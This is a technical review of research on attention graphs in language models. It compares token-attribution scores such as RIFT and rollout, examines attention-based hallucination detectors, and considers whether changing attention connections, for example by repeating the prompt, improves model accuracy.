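In a deep model, the best route usually follows the token's residual connection up to some layer, jumps once to the last position and stays there. Each step along a residual connection has a resistance between 1 and 2, because at least half of the weight stays on the token. The jump has a resistance of $2/a$ for an attention weight $a$, which is 20 if $a$ is 0.1 and 200 if $a$ is 0.01. The score therefore depends mostly on how strongly the last token attends to the input token in the layer where the route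 jumps.

For the token that held the answer, the best route had this form in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts. In 87 per cent of the lookup prompts given to Qwen3 models, the jump was at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model reads the answer from the prompt at this layer, but they didn't intervene on the layer to check.

### Results on held-out prompts

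Jin and colleagues chose RIFT after looking at exploratory data, so they needed new prompts for a fair test. Before measuring any effects on these prompts, they fixed the code, the sample sizes and the rule for success. RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and closeness to the end of the prompt in every dataset, with a 95 per cent confidence interval above zero. The test used 576 prompts in nine datasets and four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, three from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3.2.

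RIFT outperformed the other three scores in all 27 comparisons. Its correlation with the measured effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the nine datasets, while none of the others exceeded 0.37. The table groups the same prompts by task.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
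| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Effective resistance was no better than attention flow, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. In the two-step prompts, the filler text came before all the records, so the relevant tokens were near the end. This helped the score based on closeness and hurt attention flow, which gives higher scores to early tokens.

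RIFT's agreement with the results of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77 to 96 per cent of the agreement between two replacements. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. The other three scores each ranked it first in at most 13 prompts.

Much of RIFT's accuracy comes from finding the relevant records. In the lookup tasks, an indicator that marks the tokens in those records had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the effects, higher than RIFT's, but using it requires knowing the right records in advance. Among the remaining tokens, whose effects were small and noisy, RIFT's correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT is therefore better at picking out the few tokens that matter most than at ranking the rest.

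### Why adding up routes measures position

In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked tokens almost entirely by position. Jin and colleagues explain this by calculating each score for a model with at least two layers and the same conductance $c$ on every edge. The values for attention flow and effective resistance follow from counting paths that share no edges.

- **RIFT:** Every route has $L$ edges and a resistance of $L/c$. All tokens therefore get the same score, $c/L$.
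- **Attention flow:** Token $s$ can send flow to any of the $t-s+1$ positions from $s$ to $t$ in the first layer. The flow can stay at that position until the last layer and then move to $t$. Each of these routes can carry $c$, so the total is $c(t-s+1)$. No larger flow is possible, because only $t-s+1$ useful edges leave the token.
- **Effective resistance:** Splitting one unit of current equally over the same routes gives a resistance of $L/(c(t-s+1))$. The best split can only lower it, so the score is at least $c(t-s+1)/L$. It also never falls as the token moves further from the end.
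- **Rollout:** Every route has a weight of $c^L$, so the score is $c^L$ times the number of routes.

In a 28-layer model with equal edges, attention flow would score a token 100 positions before the last one about 50 times as high as the token just before the last one. Rollout would score the earlier token about $10^{26}$ times as high, and RIFT would score the two equally.

Effective resistance ranked tokens in trained models almost as if all edges in the attention graph were equal, although they are not, since each token's weights must add up to 1. Jin and colleagues also recomputed the scores using only the first few layers. For effective resistance, the correlation between a token's score and its closeness to the end of the sequence was −0.50 after two layers and −0.79 after four. For rollout, it was 0.59 after two layers, favouring late tokens, and −0.66 after all the layers. For RIFT,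 it was still only 0.14 after all the layers.

RIFT can still have its own position bias. In the three-token graph, staying at position 1 has a resistance of 1 per layer, while staying at position 3 has a resistance of 1.5 per layer. With $L$ layers, the best route from token 1 has a resistance of $L+5$, compared with $1.5L$ for token 3. RIFT therefore ranks token 1 first when there are more than ten layers.

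Attention sinks are a more practical concern, because RIFT would score them very highly even if their value vectors were tiny. If the last token gives 70 per cent of its attention to the first token in some layer, the jump from the first token has a resistance of only 2.9. The first token also has the lowest possible resistance, 1, in every layer before the jump. The 12 tokens scored in each prompt came from records, passages and filler text, so the test provides little evidence about sinks. *Contribution Weights* (2026) introduces a measure that accounts for the lengths and directions of value vectors and gives first-token sinks very little weight. In interventions, this measure identified important tokens better than attention weights did.

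Including value vectors didn't improve RIFT on the tokens that Jin and colleagues scored. When they used the lengths of the weighted value vectors as conductances, accuracy was similar on the lookup tasks but fell on the Wikipedia questions, from 0.68 to 0.57 for Qwen3 and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Llama.

### Does the whole route matter?

One route predicts influence better than all of them together, even though influence in a simplified network with fixed attention weights is the sum over all routes. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that in trained models the content that matters travels through a few strong routes, perhaps using heads that specialise in copying, while the many weak routes add up to a position effect. Their tasks also suit a single-route score, because every answer is a letter or word copied from the prompt. A summary or a judgement that depends on many sentences might not have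 one dominant route.

A related score, the widest path, does nearly as well as RIFT without adding resistances along the route. It rates each route by its weakest edge and picks the route where that edge is strongest. It tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets and was 0.04 to 0.06 behind in the others. An even simpler score takes the largest attention weight that the last token gives an input token in any layer, averaged over heads. Its correlation with the effects was 0.38 to 0.60, below RIFT but above rollout in every dataset. Most of RIFT's advantage over rollout thus comes from looking for one strong connection rather than from the rest of the graph.

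The ranking of methods also depends on how influence is defined. For the lookup tasks, Jin and colleagues also recorded two gradient-based measures. RIFT correlated best with one in six of the seven datasets and with the other in five. Rollout matched or beat RIFT for the instruction-tuned models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in one of the two prompt layouts. Gradients and token replacement can favour different scores because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while replacing a token is a large change.

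No prompt in the test was longer than 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. The Wikipedia results cover only questions that the models answered correctly. It is unknown whether RIFT works as well for long documents, written-out reasoning or much larger models. The comparison used only the standard versions of rollout and attention flow, without a correction for position.

### Average profiles and single prompts

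These results seem to conflict with those of Herasimchyk and colleagues, whose rollout used measured residual proportions and came close to measured influence in ten models. But they compared profiles averaged over many prompts (1,000 in the main experiment). They say they aim to explain position bias, not to find which tokens matter in a particular input.

A score can match the average perfectly and still fail on every prompt. Suppose each of four prompts has one important word, in a different position each time:

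| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence in prompt A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Influence in prompt B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Influence in prompt C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Influence in prompt D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average influence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score in every prompt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score matches the average exactly, but it doesn't show which word is important in any of the prompts. Herasimchyk and colleagues' predictions for ALiBi models have the same limit. They don't account for content, so an important word and an unimportant one at the same position get the same prediction.

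Jin and colleagues, by contrast, compared tokens within each prompt, and the effect of replacing a token was nearly unrelated to its position. A score that captured only position bias would do badly on their test, however accurate it was about the average.

In both studies, the standard rollout, which puts half of the weight on the residual connection, gives too much weight to early tokens. Neither study tested rollout on single prompts with measured proportions instead of the fixed half. That version should have less position bias, but it would still add up all the routes.

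### Other tests of rollout

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to test scores on 2,000 examples. They replaced highly ranked tokens' contributions to the last position with those from another run, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell. Rollout's ranking correlated with these effects at 0.49 in GPT-J 6B and 0.47 in Llama 3.1 70B. About three of the ten tokens that rollout ranked highest had almost no effect.

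Jin and colleagues found lower correlations than these for rollout. They point out that the relevant record can be anywhere in their prompts, so a bias toward early tokens does more damage.

Pramanik and colleagues' own score, HETA, reached correlations of 0.78 and 0.75. It multiplies two factors. The first is a version of rollout that accounts for each token's value vector. The second combines the change in the model's prediction when a token is masked with the curvature of the output, a second derivative that can reveal influence where the gradient is zero. Because masking measures influence directly, HETA isn't a graph score, and comparing it with rollout alone is uneven. But removing the rollout factor lowered the correlations to 0.53 and 0.51, so rollout added information that masking and curvature didn't provide.

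In another test, Pramanik and colleagues placed part of an unrelated story before a science passage and asked a question about the passage. Rollout put more weight on the story than on the evidence in all four models. The story always came first, so a bias toward early tokens would produce this result. The size of HETA's advantage is harder to interpret, because the paper reports HETA scores of up to 5.10 on this test, although by its own definition scores can't exceed 1.

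Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions about short passages. They hid up to 20 per cent of a passage's tokens from attention, starting with either the most or the least important ones according to each method. If a method ranks tokens well, hiding the most important ones should change the answer much more than hiding the least important ones. They also checked how well each method picked out the tokens of the correct answer.

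| Method | Gap between the two ways of hiding tokens | Finding the answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.006 | 0.113 |
| Rollout | 0.082 | 0.147 |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.323 | 0.565 |
| MACS | 0.315 | 0.601 |

In each layer, MACS, Lan and colleagues' own method, takes the largest attention weight from the output position to an input token across all heads. It then multiplies these weights across layers, with a minimum value so that one weak layer doesn't erase the score. Like the best routes in RIFT, it uses only direct connections to the output position, not paths through other tokens.

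Lan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that over-squashing and softmax dispersion make rollout's scores diffuse. Over-squashing alone doesn't explain well why rollout and measured influence disagree. If it weakens a distant token's effect on the answer, the measured influence should fall too, so a low score for that token would be correct. The large number of routes from early tokens is a more direct explanation for the disagreement.

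### Is attention an explanation?

These tests continue an older debate about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, mostly on classification tasks. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

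Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving a word out. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlations were at most 0.14. In one negative review, the word "waste" got much of the attention, but another set of weights that favoured "was" gave practically the same prediction, though it would suggest a different explanation.

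The correlations were much higher, about 0.65 on both tasks, in a simpler network that processed each word separately. In a recurrent network, the state at each word also contains information about the words around it, so attention to that state isn't attention to the word alone. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout for transformers because of the same mixing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into a finished model, one example at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as one explanation among several, so the existence of another possible explanation does not make it wrong.

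They also found that some of the tasks were poor tests. For the hockey and baseball posts, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.942 to 0.934. If a model barely depends on its attention weights, changing them should have little effect.

A further experiment tested attention weights from different sources in a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, weights from the original network gave a score of 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights. Weights from a second network, trained to make the same predictions with different attention, gave only 0.700. This suggests that the original weights contained information about which words matter. But on one of the four datasets, a medical task about types of anaemia, the second network's weights worked as well as the originals.

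The debate over whether attention counts as an explanation has not been settled, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). The evidence from that debate also applies only partly to language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the evidence came mostly from simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. Replacing input tokens avoids the dispute about alternative weights, because the model computes its own weights for the changed prompt.

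Experiments can also show how to combine attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes random groups of tokens from a set of training examples, measures how the output changes, and uses the results to learn a coefficient for each head. For new text, the method needs only the attention weights and these coefficients. It was about as reliable as methods that remove tokens from every new example, even where a plain average over heads and layers was quite inaccurate, and it was several times more efficient. Attention weights can therefore predict influence well, but how to combine them may have to be learned from experiments on the model.

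## Can the attention graph show that a model is hallucinating?

Language models sometimes write fluent answers that are false or that the documents in their prompt don't support. Researchers call this hallucination, but they label it in different ways. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) count any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) study systems that look up documents and put them into the prompt, and count answers that the documents don't support.

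The hypothesis behind this work is that hallucinations occur when information fails to reach the tokens where it is needed, and that this failure detectably changes the attention graph. Binkowski and colleagues suspect some form of bottleneck. If so, a detector could look for the change in attention weights that the model has already computed, without checking any facts.

The studies report detection accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

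### Eigenvalues of the Laplacian

Binkowski and colleagues' detector, LapEigvals, starts from the Laplacian (degrees minus weights) of each head's attention matrix. As the degree of a token, they use the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. In an undirected graph, the Laplacian's eigenvalues can reveal a bottleneck. Under a causal mask, however, the matrix is triangular, so they are simply its diagonal entries. For $T$ tokens they are

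$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui} \;-\; a_{ii}$$

For the three-token matrix with even attention, this gives:

| Token | Average attention received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61 | 1 | −0.39 |
| 2 | (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

A token's eigenvalue is positive if later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive, even if that token is a strong attention sink, because all its attention goes to itself.

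The formula doesn't depend on which later token attends to which earlier one. Suppose token 3 gives weights of 0.6 to token 1 and 0.2 to token 2, and token 4 gives 0.2 to token 1 and 0.6 to token 2. If tokens 3 and 4 swap these weights, information takes different routes but every eigenvalue stays the same. The eigenvalues therefore describe how much attention each token receives and how much it gives itself, which is not enough to locate a bottleneck.

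LapEigvals takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every head. In Llama 3.1 8B, that makes about 100,000 numbers per answer, which a standard compression method reduces to 512. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then learns from labelled examples to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. GPT-4o mini labelled the examples by comparing each answer with reference answers.

LapEigvals scored between 0.69 and 0.89 across six question-answering datasets and three models. Much of this performance doesn't require the Laplacian. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, LapEigvals scored 0.89, and the same classifier scored 0.84 when trained on the eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself, which are the weights each token gives to itself. An earlier score that uses these weights without training reached only 0.53.

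The classifier transfers better to questions that resemble those it was trained on. After training on TriviaQA, it scored 0.82 on NQ-Open, another collection of general-knowledge questions, almost as high as a classifier trained on NQ-Open. It scored 0.70 on CoQA, which contains conversations about a passage, and 0.52 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A classifier trained on either of those two datasets scored 0.83 on it.

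### Connecting the answer to the prompt

Bazarova and colleagues measure how strongly the answer's tokens connect to the prompt. Their detector, TOHA, turns each head's attention matrix into an undirected graph in which an edge with attention weight $w$ has length $1-w$. It treats the prompt tokens as already joined, then finds the minimum spanning forest, which is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The head's score is this total length divided by the number of answer tokens, so a high score indicates a weak connection.

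Suppose the answer has two tokens, A followed by B. A gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to a prompt token, while B gives 0.5 to a prompt token and 0.5 to A. The edge from A to the prompt has length 0.9, and B's two edges each have length 0.5. The shortest forest uses both of B's edges, for a total length of 1 and a score of 0.5. A then counts as connected to the prompt through B, although the causal mask prevents A from attending to B.

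TOHA averages the scores of at most ten heads. Bazarova and colleagues use about 100 labelled answers to choose the heads whose scores are highest for hallucinations relative to supported answers. Fifty answers work nearly as well. A few heads ranked highest across several datasets, and many of the chosen heads were among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. Copying heads tend to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy, and they did so more often in hallucinated answers.

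This last finding seems to conflict with the score. The first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it shortens the forest and makes an answer look better supported. Hallucinations can still score higher if supported answers have even stronger links to the words they copy.

TOHA can also run without labelled data by using the copying heads. On CoQA with Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.89 with the four strongest copying heads and 0.90 with heads chosen using labels. With Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.77 and 0.89, respectively.

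Across five models, TOHA scored from 0.56 on news summaries to 0.96 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. It had the best average rank among nine detectors, but SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to the same prompt, was sometimes better when it generated 20 extra answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT scored higher than TOHA on CoQA (0.95 versus 0.84) but lower on SQuAD (0.78 versus 0.87). TOHA runs about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT, even when SelfCheckGPT generates only one extra answer.

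Bazarova and colleagues also tested TOHA on Mistral 7B using attention heads chosen on a different dataset. On two summarisation datasets, the drop in score was not statistically significant, but TOHA had scored only 0.60 and 0.66 on them before the change, so its scores had little room to fall.

### From curvature to self-attention

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, looked for bottlenecks using a weighted version of curvature, which is strongly negative for edges that act as bridges. They compared curvature for hallucinated and correct answers to NQ-Open questions, using the last five layers of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most heads had lower average curvature for hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, this was true of most heads only in the last layer.

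Their detector doesn't use curvature, which takes too long to compute for long texts. It uses two substitutes, and both lose much of what made curvature interesting. The first is an edge's "outgoingness", the total attention that its two tokens give to their neighbours. Each token's weights add up to 1, so if a token doesn't count as its own neighbour, the outgoingness of an edge between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

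$$2 - a_{ii} - a_{jj}$$

This again depends only on how much tokens attend to themselves. It omits the part of the curvature formula that compares an edge with neighboring edges.

The other substitute is the joint entropy of a head's attention weights. Jalilifard and colleagues chose it because both entropy and the omitted part of curvature reach their best values when attention is even. But two measures can agree on the best case and still rank other cases differently. For $n$ tokens whose weights each sum to 1, the joint entropy is

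$$H = \log n + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of token $i$'s own weights. The first term grows with the length of the text, so this feature isn't independent of length, as the paper describes it.

A classifier trained on the entropy and three percentiles of outgoingness from each head scored between 0.74 and 0.85. It beat both LapEigvals and EigenScore, a detector that compares several answers, in 13 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. The average gain was about 3.4 percentage points, though many of the margins were below one point. How answers are labelled may affect scores more than this. Binkowski and colleagues' own test of LapEigvals on NQ-Open with Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 0.83. Jalilifard and colleagues measured 0.76 in a setup they describe as identical except for the model that labelled the answers. In a manual check, 87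 to 92 per cent of the new labels were correct.

| | LapEigvals | TOHA | Outgoingness and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5 | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B |
| Tasks | Six question-answering datasets | Question answering and summaries | TruthfulQA and NQ-Open |
| AUROC | 0.69–0.89 | 0.56–0.96 | 0.74–0.85 |
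| Labelled answers needed | Hundreds to thousands | 50–100, or none with copying heads | Hundreds to thousands |
| Use on new datasets | Good on similar questions, near chance on some others | Little loss on summaries | No test reported |

The scores in the table aren't directly comparable, because the datasets and labels differ.

### Measures that ignore direction

In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) examine what such detectors could measure even in principle. They divide each attention weight by the square root of the total attention that its source token receives, which gives a matrix $M$. Transposing $M$ swaps its rows and columns and so reverses every arrow in the graph. For two tokens, compare

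$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In $M$, token 2 reads from token 1, and in $M^T$, token 1 reads from token 2. A matrix and its transpose always have the same singular values, which here are 1 and 0. Any score computed from singular values alone is therefore the same for both directions of flow, as is any score computed from the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, $\frac12(M+M^T)$. Dahlem and colleagues call this orientation blindness.

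The theorem is correct, but it matters less for decoders than for models without a causal mask. In a decoder, the mask fixes the direction of every edge, so no detector has to distinguish an attention matrix from its reverse.

Dahlem and colleagues also list LapEigvals among the blind methods, but its formula doesn't fit that description. Transposing the finished Laplacian leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, but reversing the attention matrix before building the Laplacian can change them. In the three-token example, the reversed matrix gives eigenvalues of 0, 0 and 0, whereas the original gave −0.39, −0.08 and 0. The theorem covers a different, symmetric Laplacian.

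### Capacity and asymmetry

Dahlem and colleagues use two kinds of measure. For capacity, they use conductance $\phi$, the Cheeger constant of a graph in which every token appears twice, once as a reader and once as a source. A low value indicates a bottleneck. They estimate $\phi$ from the second singular value of $M$, $\sigma_2$, and its singular vectors. They also use $\sigma_2$ itself as a measure, since it is close to 1 when conductance is low.

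For even attention, cuts between earlier and later tokens have a simple formula. If the cut comes after token $t$, the later tokens give the first $t$ tokens a total weight of $tu$, where $u = \frac{1}{t+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$. The weights attached to the first $t$ tokens, in both their roles, add up to $t(2+u)$. The conductance of the cut is therefore at least

$$\frac{tu}{t(2+u)} = \frac{u}{2+u}$$

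For three tokens and a cut after the first, $u$ is 5/6 and the conductance is 5/17, or 0.29. This bound shrinks for cuts near the end of a text, but the actual conductance rises again there because the group after the cut is the smaller one. Dahlem and colleagues prove that the conductance of such a cut is never below 1/5, however long the text. With a sliding window, the conductance has no such lower limit. In a text of 1,000 tokens with a window of 10, a cut in the middle has a conductance of at most 0.02.

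The floor is a reference point, not a threshold for hallucination. On the three benchmarks tested, 18 to 19 per cent of heads in GPT-2 fell below it, compared with 45 to 63 per cent in Pythia-160M and 80 to 82 per cent in the decoder of Flan-T5. These differences reflect the choice of model more than the content of its answers.

The asymmetry coefficient $G$ is the size of the antisymmetric part, $\frac12(M-M^T)$, divided by the size of $M$, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $G$ doesn't record direction either, because transposing $M$ only changes the signs in the antisymmetric part. In a decoder, it has an even simpler meaning. Each entry below the diagonal has a zero opposite it, so

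$$G^2 = \frac12 \cdot \frac{\text{sum of squared entries off the diagonal}}{\text{sum of all squared entries}}$$

$G$ is 0 if every token attends only to itself, and it cannot exceed 0.71. Like outgoingness, it mainly reflects how much tokens attend to themselves.

### Answer length as a confounder

Length can make a useless detector look good. On a sample from HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies correct and hallucinated answers, Dahlem and colleagues found that answer length alone scored 0.96, higher than nearly every result above. It scored 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. (Binkowski and colleagues also used questions from HaluEval, but their models wrote their own answers, so the 0.96 doesn't apply to their test.)

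Text length can easily affect attention measures. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, tokens give themselves an average of 29 per cent of their attention in a 10-token text and 5 per cent in a 100-token text. A classifier that uses self-attention could therefore learn to recognise long answers rather than hallucinations.

To correct for this, Dahlem and colleagues group answers of similar length, remove the remaining linear effect of length within each group, and compare hallucinated with correct answers only within groups. Length alone then scores about 0.50. Capacity measures still score 0.62 to 0.84, with the highest value for Pythia-160M on HaluEval. In five newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they score 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, all methods score between 0.50 and 0.57. $G$ usually scores 0.53 to 0.63, and adding it to a classifier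 that already has the capacity measures raises the score by only 0.012 on average.

These figures are still somewhat inflated. Dahlem and colleagues use the labels to decide whether a high or a low value indicates hallucination, so no measure can score below 0.5. In HaluEval, almost none of the shortest answers and almost all of the longest ones are hallucinated, so a fair comparison is possible mainly among answers of medium length.

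Hallucinated answers can have lower or higher conductance than correct ones, depending on the dataset. In Pythia-160M, their conductance is lower on HaluEval, as a bottleneck would produce, but slightly higher on MedHallu, as if attention were spread too thinly. A detector calibrated on one benchmark would use the wrong direction on the other, so Dahlem and colleagues recommend setting the direction with 50 to 100 labelled examples for each new use.

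Dahlem and colleagues regard this reversal as a successful prediction because their theory allows for failures at both extremes, but that is weaker than predicting which extreme each dataset would show. Answer length could also explain the reversal, since hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu. The researchers report that the reversal persists when they control for length, though that control is weakest on HaluEval.

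The questions may be another confounder. LapEigvals uses the attention matrix of the whole text, and for a trivia question with a short answer, most tokens belong to the prompt. The classifier could therefore learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and nothing about how the model produced a particular answer. It would then work on similar questions but fail on different ones, which is roughly how LapEigvals transferred.

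### Do bottlenecks cause hallucinations?

The detectors work well enough to show that attention weights contain information about whether an answer is correct, but they are much weaker evidence that bottlenecks are the reason.

Jalilifard and colleagues found opposite attention patterns in different models. Hallucinated answers had more widely spread attention (high "outgoingness") in Llama and Mistral, but more attention from tokens to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3. They describe both patterns as impaired sharing of context, even though they define high outgoingness as a sign of broader sharing. This makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because both too much and too little spreading count as confirmation.

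Simple statistics may also be enough. The classifier in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses only how far each head's attention is from an even spread, with no measure of graph structure. It predicts correctness about as well as existing methods, and most of its signal is in the middle layers and on names and numbers. Dahlem and colleagues tested the role of structure more directly by comparing attention matrices with randomised ones that kept the total attention each token received. After this correction, conductance scored only 0.51 to 0.57, so its signal came mostly from which tokens receive attention. But $\sigma_2$ still scored 0.72 to 0.80, which is the best evidence here that the pattern of connections adds information.

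Many wrong answers can't result from losing information in the prompt, because the prompt never contained it. In Binkowski and colleagues' main setup, the prompt for a TriviaQA question contains five unrelated examples and the question, so the answer has to come from what the model learned in training. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish impaired information sharing from missing knowledge or ordinary attention sinks. In Dahlem and colleagues' tests, the models processed answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of writing their own, so the signal could reflect how a model reads unusual text rather than how it makes errors while writing.

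TOHA has the most plausible connection to a mechanism, because its tasks supply the source text and its best heads are often copying heads. But weak links to the prompt could be a result of the hallucination rather than its cause, because a copying head has nothing to match once the model has written a name that isn't in the source. A correct paraphrase might also have weak links, which could be one reason TOHA does worse on summaries than on questions with short answers. A direct test would be to strengthen the weak links and check whether the answers improve, but none of these studies changed the attention weights.

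## Does changing the graph improve the model?

If the shape of the attention graph causes a failure, changing that shape should make the failure less common. Interventions can therefore test causal claims, which the hallucination detectors could not do. But an improvement doesn't establish the cause by itself. For instance, repeating a prompt gives information new routes to the answer, but it also gives the model more positions to compute with and moves every fact closer to the end. Rewiring in graph learning raises similar doubts, since it helps on some datasets and not on others.

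A good control keeps such side effects and removes only the new routes. For example, a researcher could repeat the prompt but block the second copy from reading the first. If the gain disappears, the routes matter. To show that the original problem was over-squashing, the researcher would also need to find that the output became more sensitive to the distant token and that the gain was largest where the bottleneck was tightest. An intervention can also help by adding a connection that the causal mask had ruled out, which is different from relieving an existing connection that carried too much information.

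### Cutting and restoring one set of edges

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) reports the most thorough causal test. It evaluated 21 open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about short passages. Accuracy was 69.3 per cent when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 per cent when it came after them. When the passage comes last, the attention mask prevents the option tokens from attending to it, so their hidden states contain no information about which option the passage supports.

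Ok and Lee also tested two rival explanations. One was that the passage-last order was merely unfamiliar to the models, but five examples of it raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The other was that the models forgot the options while reading the passage, but they recalled the options about as well as in the other order, or better. In BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask, the order made almost no difference.

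They then changed the connections directly:

| Prompt and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from reading it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Accuracy falls when the connection is removed and rises when it is restored, as a causal explanation predicts. The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret. Blocking the edges left accuracy 12 points lower than putting the passage last, although the options can't attend to the passage in either case. Some of the drop must therefore come from disturbing a trained model's attention, and cutting an equal number of other edges would show how much. Repeating the options recovered 56 per cent of the gap, but it also moved them next to the answer.

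These results show that the mask matters, but they aren't evidence of over-squashing. When the passage comes last, it has no edges to the options, so no such edges could be overloaded. The last token has a direct edge from every word of the passage, but accuracy was nearly the same as when Ok and Lee left the passage out, so those edges were of little use on their own.

### Repeating the whole prompt

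A more general remedy is to give the model the whole prompt twice. Every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first, including the words that come after it in the text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the number of edges in each layer rises from 5,050 to 20,100. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) had already tested this on questions and found that tokens in the second copy do attend to later words in the first.

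Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven commercial models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. The largest gain was on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so extra positions alone can't explain the improvement.

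But full stops contain no information, so this control doesn't separate the effect of new routes from that of a second chance to process the same words. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer control on text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts so that a computer can compare them. With the input repeated, embeddings scored 68.0 on sentence-similarity tasks. Blocking the second copy from reading the first lowered the score to 54.3, while masking another region of the attention matrix left it at 67.9. At least for embeddings, the benefit of repetition depends on the connections between the copies.

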